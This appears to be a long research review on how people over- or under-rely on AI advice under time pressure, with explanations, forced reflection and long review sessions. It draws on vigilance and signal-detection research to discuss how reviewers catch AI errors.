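In some experiments, people follow AI less when they are short of time. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to study a problem from the time they had to make a final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of the initial study time depended on the task. Participants generally stuck to their first answers.

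This seems to contradict Rastogi and colleagues, who found that more time led people away from the AI's answer. Both results make sense if people under a deadline tend to keep the answer they already have. Those who see the AI's answer first would need time to move away from it, while those who have already answered would need time to consider the AI's suggestion and change their minds. The alien experiment supports only half of this explanation, because people who answered before seeing the advice accepted slightly more faulty advice under pressure, not less. However, they were under time pressure at both stages of their decision.

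In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), which set no deadline, people who took longer over a decision were better at rejecting wrong AI advice but also rejected more correct advice. The researchers measured decision time but did not control it, so disagreeing with the AI may have made people slower. Still, the result suggests that slower reviewers do not always make better use of AI, because taking longer may reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance.

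### Puzzles with an optional chatbot

In the experiments above, the AI's advice appeared on the screen without being requested, whereas people using a chatbot have to decide to ask. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, treat AI as a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation. They call adopting its answers with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

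The experiments used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI could consult GPT-4o as often as they liked. For each question, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation.

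In Study 1, Shaw and Nave tested 359 people, 121 of them without AI. Those without AI got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access to a chatbot got 71.0% right when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chatbot on slightly more than half the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% among people without AI, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

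The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot's wrong answers were the intuitive ones, and people without AI got more than half the questions wrong, so many would have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm. If the chatbot affected only people who opened it, its wrong answers lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points.

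Study 2 added time pressure. Of its 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds for each question and 257 had no limit. Everyone had access to the chatbot except on one randomly placed question, which measured how they did alone.

| Measure | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which people opened the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Right advice followed, once opened | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Wrong advice followed, once opened | 74.6% | 72.3% |
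| Accuracy on the question without AI | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Accuracy on all questions with AI available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Accuracy of frequent users when the AI was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy of frequent users when the AI was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |
| Accuracy of people who used the AI once or never | 51.5% | 34.0% |

Time pressure did not make people open the chatbot more often or follow more of its wrong answers. They seem to have followed fewer of its right answers, but the difference between the effects of pressure on following right and wrong answers was not statistically significant. Shaw and Nave counted a missed deadline as a wrong answer, so some people may have read the chatbot's right answer but run out of time before typing it.

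In Shaw and Nave's pooled data from all their studies, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both without AI and when the AI was right. The chatbot's right answers raised scores under the deadline but did not reduce the loss that the deadline caused. Shaw and Nave nevertheless conclude that accurate AI can reduce the effects of time pressure. Frequent users, who opened the chatbot at least twice, did get 71.3% right under the time limit when it was accurate, but they had chosen to use it often and differed from the others in ways such as trusting AI more.

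The pooled data also include cases in which people opened the chatbot and it was wrong. Under time pressure, people rejected its answer and found the right one in 6.2% of these cases, about 12 percentage points less often than without time pressure. They rejected its answer but still got the question wrong in 13.8%, about 8 points more often. Reviewers may therefore need time to correct an error as well as to notice it.

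In Study 3, Shaw and Nave gave 450 participants no deadline. They paid some of them 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a lottery and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% among the others, and followed slightly more of the right advice. Because they received the money and the feedback together, the two effects cannot be separated. The feedback may have mattered more, since people facing higher stakes in *Raising the Stakes* tended to be worse at resisting wrong advice.

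### Planted errors and ordinary use

A chatbot that gives a tempting wrong answer half the time is useful for an experiment because every participant sees several errors, but it poorly represents tools that people would choose to keep using. Participants had only seven questions to discover how unreliable it was, and in Studies 1 and 2 nobody told them which answers were wrong. Real errors may also be easier or harder to notice than these, because nobody selects them to match human intuition.

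This chatbot helped on average, even though half its answers were wrong. People with access to it got about 51% right, compared with 46% for those without. Access raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong. If people used it the same way whatever its accuracy, access would help as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time, and with one wrong answer in 20, they would get about 69% right. But people would probably trust a more accurate chatbot more and catch fewer of its errors, so the 69% figure is only a rough guide.

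Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational, and that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best choice. But people may not notice when they are deferring. The experiments recorded participants' answers but not their thoughts, so they cannot show how much scrutiny preceded each answer. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports the researchers' argument that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, a claim far broader than seven puzzles can establish.

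The alien puzzles also differ from real work because all the information needed to check the advice was on the screen, while a benefits officer may have to find a missing document. Swaroop and colleagues add that unfamiliar logic puzzles may make people think carefully anyway. Most participants in these experiments were also novices. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) points out that emergency clinicians, by contrast, are trained to make risky decisions quickly, though biases can still affect them.

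A countdown may also feel different from a heavy workload. Rosbach and colleagues note that pressure in pathology usually comes from the number of cases waiting, not from a fixed limit on each one. A reviewer with a queue can spend ten minutes on a difficult case and save time on easy ones, as in models of tight time budgets. A fixed countdown removes that choice, so it may exaggerate the harm. The experiments could also understate the harm, because a queue can last all day and none of them lasted that long.

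### Adding a second task

Even with enough time, people can have too many things to attend to. Rosbach and colleagues report that research on older kinds of automation found overreliance mainly when people were doing several tasks at once, though it also occurs during single tasks. Recent experiments have mostly examined whether busy people hand work over to a computer, rather than whether they accept its mistakes.

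*Offloading under cognitive load* (Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) used a task that takes up people's full attention without a second task. Nineteen identical objects moved around a screen for 11 seconds, and participants tracked up to six that had been highlighted at the start. They gained a point for each correct identification and lost a point for each mistake. People can usually track about four objects. Working alone, 26 students chose to track 3.42 on average. When a computer partner tracked the remaining targets, they chose 2.68 on average and were more accurate on those.

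The computer never made a mistake, so the students would have earned the most points by giving it all the work, but they kept nearly half for themselves. Another 26 students did much the same, even though the researchers had told them that the computer was flawless. Some people may have just wanted something to do. But the result is closer to underreliance than overreliance, and it suggests that high cognitive load does not automatically make people hand over all the work they can.

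The students in the 2023 experiments had no other task on which to use the attention they saved. In a 2024 follow-up, *A bonus task boosts people's willingness to offload cognition to an algorithm*, people became more willing to hand over the tracking when they had the option of a second task. Knowing what the algorithm could do had the same effect. Someone who reviews AI drafts while answering messages may likewise leave more to the AI because they have another use for their attention. That could be sensible if the tool is reliable. The 2023 experiments cannot show whether busy people would also miss more errors, because the computer was always right.

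A larger trial, *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations* (Yunshu Cao, 2026), may help answer part of that question. The plan, registered in August, is to give about 600 people in China and the United States eight reasoning tasks each, varying both the difficulty of the task and whether the AI's recommendation is right. If difficulty increases overreliance, accuracy should fall most on hard tasks with wrong advice. But people are also less likely to solve a hard task alone, so following the AI more often could be reasonable. The trial does not include a second task. Its registry entry, last updated on 20 August 2026, contains no results. The intervention is due to end on 11 November and the trial in February 2027.

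## Experiments with explanations, answer format and forced reflection

An employer who cannot give reviewers more time can still change what an AI tool shows them. A well-chosen source passage might cut a check from six minutes to thirty seconds. A required question makes it slower to approve a draft without reading it. Researchers have tested both approaches, with mixed results.

### The price of checking

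In most experiments, people accepted wrong AI answers about as often with an explanation as without one, and sometimes more often. Around 2020, many researchers had expected explanations to help people catch mistakes, because a bad reason should reveal a bad answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) suggests that checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone answering a question about a passage may have to read the whole passage anyway to judge the AI's reasoning.

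On their account, people choose between doing the task themselves, checking the AI's answer and accepting it unchecked by weighing the effort of each option against the benefit of being right. The delegation model puts a similar choice into equations. Suppose a benefits officer needs 6 minutes to decide a case by hand, 10% of the AI's drafts are wrong, and each missed error later takes up 20 minutes of the officer's time. Accepting every draft then takes an average of 2 minutes per case. If the AI's explanation takes 5 minutes to check, checking and redoing the wrong drafts takes an average of 5.6 minutes per case, so the officer saves time by accepting every draft. If the explanation takes 30 seconds to check, the average falls to 1.1 minutes, and checking is faster.

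Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes. People recruited online had to say which of four exits led out. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference in small or medium mazes. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), where people could check a suggestion by following the line instead of solving the maze themselves. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but took more work to follow, and overreliance was no lower with them than with the suggestion alone. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

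People also accepted fewer wrong maze exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. *Raising the Stakes* found the opposite tendency. The results may differ because extra effort always reveals the error in a maze, but on a harder judgement it may only make people more anxious to agree with the AI.

The mazes also made it unusually easy to spot errors from the explanations, because every wrong suggestion came with a visibly broken route. But an AI system that gets a benefits ruling wrong can write a fluent justification with no obvious flaw.

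### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) generalised this in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted source, the reader needs to check nothing else. But if it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, which may be negative. They also argued that, for a single decision, it hardly matters whether the explanation describes how the AI really reached its answer, as long as people can check it.

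Fok and Weld compiled 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In five, the explanations let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. Only three of the other 24 showed such a gain, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. But Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, so their classification may be circular, which is also de Jong's complaint about the use of germane load.

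Many decisions can also be checked only partly or not at all. Nobody can verify a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Even in a maze, someone who sees that a route crosses a wall knows that this route fails, but not whether another one works. Similarly, a reviewer who finds that a cited page does not support a claim still does not know whether the claim is true.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the fact, and a third had an explanation written by a language model. The paragraphs and the explanation both saved time. People with the paragraphs judged the facts about as accurately as people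 with the full article, but people with the explanation accepted more of the facts and missed more errors.

This experiment suggests that the main benefit of putting a source passage beside each claim is speed, although Cognitive Load Theory implies that it should help reviewers catch more errors. The results also suggest that the full article may work better for complicated answers, where three paragraphs can leave out something important. The researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, which put the explanations at a disadvantage. A model told to look for mistakes might have helped more.

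Explanations may do less harm when people also have the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. Explanations did not increase overreliance, and participants reported using the evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. This result applies to people who read the evidence, and a reviewer with sixty cases to finish probably opens fewer sources than people in an experiment.

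### When people cannot check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who had little chance of verifying the AI's answers. They gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek R1, an older reasoning model. Half the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw something different alongside the answers. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

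| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| A case for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| A case for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations, which argue for and against an answer, help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. Showing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 2. Overall accuracy was 60.4% with either the full reasoning or the two-sided explanation, compared with 53.8% with the answer alone. The two-sided explanation looks safer if accepting a wrong answer is the worse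 mistake, but each percentage for wrong answers rests on about 100 judgements, so a gap of 6 points could easily be due to chance.

Explanations can also raise accuracy just by making people agree more often with an AI that is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations increased how much of the correct advice people followed, from 69.9% to 74.6%, but barely changed how much of the incorrect advice they rejected (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them).

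Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and its specifications. Conflicting verdicts did not change their decisions, though they might have served as a warning to look harder. People followed the AI more when the two matched, although the researchers had chosen cars for which the AI was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. Showing the separate verdicts raised acceptance of correct advice by 4.9 points and lowered rejection of incorrect advice by 6.1. If people behaved the same way with a weaker AI, seeing the separate verdicts would reduce their accuracy whenever the AI was right less than about 55% of the time.

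The group with the most information got 66.9% of the cars right, but participants would have scored 75% by accepting all the advice. Fok and Weld object to measures of reliance that ignore this gap. They would call reliance appropriate when the AI is more likely than the person to be right, even if it turns out to be wrong. By their standard, many participants who "successfully" rejected wrong advice were following a poor strategy. The experiment gave every car equal weight, but some errors matter much more than others in practice, so an employer might still want people to look for errors.

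*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring justifications by whether they help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Unlike a simple count of correct decisions, this measure would distinguish the highlighted maze route from the used-car explanations.

### Making people think before they accept

Making AI advice easier to check helps only people who decide to check it. Cognitive forcing is meant to influence that decision. Doctors had used forms of it for years, such as checklists and a compulsory pause before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) then applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

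They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had one of three forcing designs: they had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer. (Swaroop and colleagues later tested a version of the last design under time pressure.)

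| Measure | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient removed | | 64% | 48% |
| Whole answer right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing reduced overreliance when choosing which ingredient to remove from 64% to 48%. On the meals the AI got wrong, people with forcing still did much worse than people with no AI. Forcing also did not change accuracy across all meals. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of them, the averages imply that people with forcing removed the right ingredient on about 67% of the meals the AI got right, compared with about 72% for people who saw the advice at once. The designs apparently made people more sceptical of good advice as well as bad, which is worthwhile only if following bad advice does more harm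 than rejecting good advice.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best from the system's errors, but the evidence for this is mixed. Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex. However, they rated the task as equally difficult with and without forcing, and the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system frequently could have been due to chance. A clearer pattern was that individuals who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

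The researchers also used a short questionnaire to compare people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who do not, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who scored high. Among those who scored low, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved about equally at picking the ingredient to remove, by 21 and 17 points, but low scorers improved less at finding a good replacement. A reviewer who dislikes effortful thinking may therefore notice that a draft is wrong and still not correct it.

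Researchers have since tried to make forcing less of an obstacle. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, Sander de Jong (not the critic of Cognitive Load Theory), Paananen and Tag (2025) gave people explanations with missing parts to fill in themselves. They report that these partial explanations reduced overreliance both in finding the shortest path through a network (264 people) and in correcting spelling and grammar (210 people). The results varied with people's need for cognition and the difficulty of the task. Completion problems, which Cognitive Load Theory recommends for students, work in a similar way.

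Forced reflection has been less successful with longer text, where people can do more than accept or reject the AI's answer. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people to answer staff questions from a company document, with help from a language model that sometimes invented facts. Some had to read the document or write their own answer first. These requirements improved the quality of the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the harm from invented facts. Some participants wrote a correct answer but did not use it to judge the AI's text, which they added to the end even where the two contradicted each other.

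### Questions about an AI's plan

AI systems now often present a plan before or alongside a long piece of work, which gives a reviewer something shorter to check. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (January 2026) tested whether asking reviewers questions about the plan improves their review. They gave 214 people five workplace writing tasks, each with a plan and draft from GPT-4o. Three of the five contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

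The groups' ratings of overall workload on NASA-TLX questions did not differ significantly. People rated the assumption questions alone as less mentally demanding than the two exercises together. This is encouraging for designers who worry that forced reflection will exhaust people, but ratings can miss extra load, as may have happened when White and colleagues' students read code.

The results on overreliance are harder to interpret. People who answered the assumption questions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and people who answered the "what if" questions accepted the most. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no questions. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumption questions reduced overreliance most effectively. But when they adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, the odds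 of judging the drafts accurately were about 0.45 times as high for people who answered those questions as for people with no questions. Because the two analyses conflict, the study only weakly supports either kind of question.

Interviews with 12 other people suggest how such questions might help. Participants who had skipped the plan went back to it, and some reopened source material they had overlooked. They also tended to use the "what if" questions to double-check the plan's logic rather than to imagine a different outcome. In the main experiment, people found the two exercises together more helpful than either alone, although the combination did not detectably improve their judgements. An employer who relies on staff opinions about which forcing design helped them could therefore easily choose the wrong one.

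### AI that sometimes gives no advice

A designer can also remove some of the advice instead of adding questions. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. For roughly half the participants, the AI gave no advice on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers told them that it gave advice when its input was likely to help. The AI advised everyone on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to its recommendation.

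The effect depended on how expert people thought they were:

| Participants | AI always advises | AI sometimes withholds advice |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% in self-rated financial skill: advice accepted | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else: advice accepted | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Top 30%: mental burden, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Everyone else: mental burden | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The fall among less confident people could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses was significant. How expert people felt predicted their response, while their actual accuracy at the start did not. Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people find it tiring to keep reconciling the AI's view with their own, and that a few decisions without advice give them a rest. Less confident people depend on the advice and gain nothing from losing it.

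The burden ratings only loosely fit that account. The researchers estimate that lower burden explains about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose among confident people. They also measured burden only at the end, so people who had accepted more advice may have remembered the task as easier. Another possible explanation is that constant advice annoyed confident people. When the AI stayed silent for one group, it recommended a different but equally good option to the other. The researchers found no sign that people who met more disagreement accepted less advice later. This is evidence against the annoyance explanation, but it isn't decisive because the confident group had only 115 people.

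Having the AI sometimes withhold advice seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance more than it produced a gain. On questions that confident people first got wrong, acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session when the AI always advised, and rose from 60.6% to 67.2% when it sometimes withheld advice. These figures are based on only 182 decisions.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to reviewers. All the advice was good, so accepting more of it could not do harm, and the experiment can't show whether confident people would also have accepted more bad advice. The AI also withheld advice at random. A real system would withhold it when its answer was uncertain, which should improve the remaining advice, but people would then have to judge the hardest cases without any. Less confident reviewers might therefore lose help where they need it.

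### Length and confidence wording

Most AI answers come without a forcing question or a gap, and readers have to judge them partly by how they sound. Palod and colleagues cite *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025), which found that people overestimate language models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own confidence in each answer, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

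Changing an answer's length usually changes its content too, so it is hard to say how long an answer should be. In the entrance-exam experiment, people accepted more right answers when they saw the model's full reasoning than when they saw a summary, but they accepted wrong answers at about the same rate. If that gap is real, the summary left out something useful. Yet participants rated both displays among the least helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer. In Wang, Bilal and Zaman's conversation data, dense long answers also seemed to cause more trouble than long answers in general. A word limit alone could therefore remove information that a reviewer needs.

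Telling people how confident the AI is has had mixed results. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced overreliance when people looked up facts. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who were shown the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain did no better than people who saw only the explanation. Palod and colleagues describe earlier work in which confidence scores helped people match their trust to the AI's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. A score of 70% means that about three in ten such answers are wrong, but it doesn't help a reviewer find which ones. Scores are more useful for deciding which cases to check, as with the benefits officer's flagged pile.

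Inconsistencies and sources seem to help more, because they give people something to check. According to Palod and colleagues, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. This supports the earlier suspicion that repetition can help a reviewer if the repeated parts can contradict each other.

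### What developers ask of their models

AI developers publish guidelines that cover some of these choices. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to be thorough without being redundant, and to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. It also asks them to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the disruption of stopping to ask a question. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks for calibrated confidence and discourages needless caveats. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and easy to reverse. Anthropic considers the best time to pause to be just before a potentially destructive action. It adds that Claude works so fast that it may have to take active steps to keep its work open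 to human oversight.

The experiments partly support the advice on redundancy and confidence. Padding can raise people's confidence without improving the answer, and a caveat attached to every answer cannot help anyone find the wrong ones. Lepine and colleagues' result on unrequested subtasks also supports keeping answers to the question. But a short, clear, calibrated answer may still be impossible to check. The experiments by Irons and colleagues suggest that a model should show the passage its answer rests on instead of a fluent justification, even if this makes the reply longer.

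The evidence on interruptions is more indirect. On the cost-benefit account, a pause is most worthwhile when a mistake would be serious and the person can quickly see whether the action is right, which fits Anthropic's advice about destructive actions. Frequent pauses could lose their effect, as the permission warnings did for the students in Vance and colleagues' study. A request such as "Delete 4,000 files?" also gives a reviewer too little information to judge it well, however rarely it appears. A list of the affected folders, with the date each was last used, would let the reviewer verify the action before authorising it.

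## Experiments on attention and fatigue over long sessions

The experiments on deadlines and explanations were short, but reviewers may check drafts all day. Most of what psychologists know about attention over long sessions comes from older experiments without AI, in which people watched for rare signals.

### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that revealed German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes how the Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem and the psychologist Norman Mackworth recreated it in a laboratory. In his clock test, published in 1948, a pointer moved round a dial in small steps and people had to report the occasional double step. Their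 accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more gradually over the rest of the two-hour session.

Many later experiments found this vigilance decrement, usually with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, compares results from three laboratories where signals came about 30 times an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one, and from roughly 70% to just over 50% in the other two. Mackworth found that urging people to pay attention had no effect. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline.

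A double step in the clock test lasts only a moment, whereas an AI draft stays on the screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast with medical screening, where the image remains until the expert moves on. In 1971 the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that performance does not decline at all over time when signals stay in view. That conclusion may be too strong for long documents, because a reviewer can stop reading carefully while the text is still there. But it suggests that the clock test is a better model of supervising an AI agent live than of reviewing a finished draft.

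### Too much effort or too little to do

Psychologists have two main explanations for the decrement. According to the overload account, watching for rare signals is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource, which people cannot replenish while they keep watching. According to the underload account, the work is too dull to hold people's attention, so they respond automatically or start thinking about something else.

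Several findings support the overload explanation. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that performance declines more steeply when the task is harder, and that lack of sleep seems to make this worse. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes an experiment in which accuracy fell further over time when people also had to remember locations. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that early boredom theories could not explain why people find these tasks tiring and stressful.

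Other findings favour underload. A telephone call could easily bring back a wandering mind, but it is hard to see how it could restore a depleted resource. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources of signals for hours with little or no decline, although they missed plenty of signals throughout. If effort alone caused the decrement, these tasks should have produced a large one. In another experiment, however, people who watched three displays got worse from the first signal. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for rare or common targets, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

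The two explanations are compatible, since people's minds may wander because concentrating has become tiring. This idea is close to the resource-control theory, which *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* tests. According to that theory, people have as much attention as before but lose control over where it goes. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation will cover every case.

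### The dispute over ego depletion

In the 1990s the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed a better-known theory, ego depletion, in which self-control also draws on a limited mental resource that can run out. If so, people who have just resisted a temptation should do worse on an unrelated task that also needs self-control. Many small experiments seemed to confirm this. Dozens of laboratories later repeated such tests, following plans fixed in advance, and the average effects in the large multi-site projects were close to zero.

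Defenders of the theory replied that the first task in these projects was too easy or too short to deplete anyone. If so, a few minutes of ordinary effort would not deplete a reviewer, although early researchers claimed to find ego depletion after that much effort.

The failed replications make ego depletion a weak basis for predicting how reviewers will behave, including whether they will show the "decision fatigue" that some researchers have reported in courts and clinics. They do not cast doubt on the vigilance decrement, which many laboratories have found within a single task. They also do not rule out mental fatigue after hours of work, which Gergelyfi and colleagues studied using two hours of Sudoku.

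### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer who starts missing more errors may have become worse at telling good drafts from bad, or less willing to object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates these two possibilities.

In this theory, every draft gives the reviewer some impression of being wrong. The impression is stronger on average for drafts that really are wrong, but it varies, so some sound drafts look worse than some faulty ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how strong the impression must be before the reviewer objects. A neutral criterion lies halfway between the averages and has the value 0, and higher values mean a greater readiness to approve. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width:

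errors caught = Φ(d′/2 − c)

sound drafts flagged = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ(x) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve below x. The table applies these formulas to 1,000 invented drafts, 50 of them wrong. The last row adds a reviewer who approves some drafts without looking at them.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Sound drafts flagged | Errors caught, out of 50 | Needless flags, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
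| Sensitivity 2, neutral criterion | 84% | 16% | 42 | 151 |
| Sensitivity 2, criterion shifted 0.8 towards approval | 58% | 4% | 29 | 34 |
| Sensitivity 1.2, neutral criterion | 73% | 27% | 36 | 261 |
| Sensitivity 2, neutral criterion, 30% of drafts approved unread | 59% | 11% | 29 | 106 |

Measured by missed errors alone, the shift towards approval did more damage than the loss of sensitivity, but it is easier to correct. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 can return to catching 84% of errors just by objecting more readily, and will flag no more sound drafts than before the shift. Reminding reviewers of the harm a missed error can do might be enough.

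The same reminder would work badly on a reviewer whose sensitivity had dropped to 1.2. To catch 84% of errors, that reviewer would have to flag 42% of the sound drafts. Rest, a clearer layout or more information would be better remedies, because they could make wrong drafts easier to recognise. A stricter standard or a clearer layout doesn't help with drafts that nobody reads. An employer therefore needs to know how many sound drafts a reviewer flags, as well as how many errors the reviewer misses.

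### What changes during a long watch

The first two studies to apply signal detection theory disagreed. According to *The vigilance decrement*, Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded in 1963 that people became more reluctant to report a signal. In the same year, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that people became less able to detect one. A 1977 review by John Swets, one of the theory's developers, favoured the first explanation. People became more reluctant to report signals in nearly every experiment, but their ability to detect them fell in only some, by about 20%.

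In a 1979 analysis, Raja Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard they remembered. It did not fall when the signal and its background appeared together. His rule was too narrow, since a 1995 analysis of 42 studies found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions. Parasuraman's finding gives another reason to show a reviewer the rule or source beside the draft, because a reviewer who works fast from memory is in roughly the situation where he found losses.

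Some of those losses in sensitivity may not be real. In many vigilance tasks, people almost never report a signal that isn't there, so their false alarm rate can hardly fall. If they become more reluctant to respond, they miss more signals without making noticeably fewer false alarms, and the standard calculation gives a lower sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues tested this possibility in 2016 by asking people to watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. Some participants' streams also included other creatures as lures. Sensitivity appeared to fall when the researchers counted every word, but when they compared only the animals with the lures, only the criterion (how readily people responded) had changed. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the older evidence.

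Lapses, in which people stop paying attention altogether, are a third possible change. McCarley and Yamani (2021) estimated all three separately and found evidence for each. When other researchers applied the same method to a large earlier dataset, they found evidence for lapses in place of the earlier evidence for lower sensitivity.

People may shift towards approval because they have learned to expect few mistakes, rather than because they are tired. In 1978 A. Craig analysed 30 published studies and argued that people begin by expecting too many signals and respond less often as they learn how rare the signals are. Someone new to an AI tool may similarly start out suspicious, find few mistakes and relax, and a night's sleep would not reverse what they had learned. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who use AI said that repeated success made further checking seem less worthwhile.

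### Monitoring automation alongside other work

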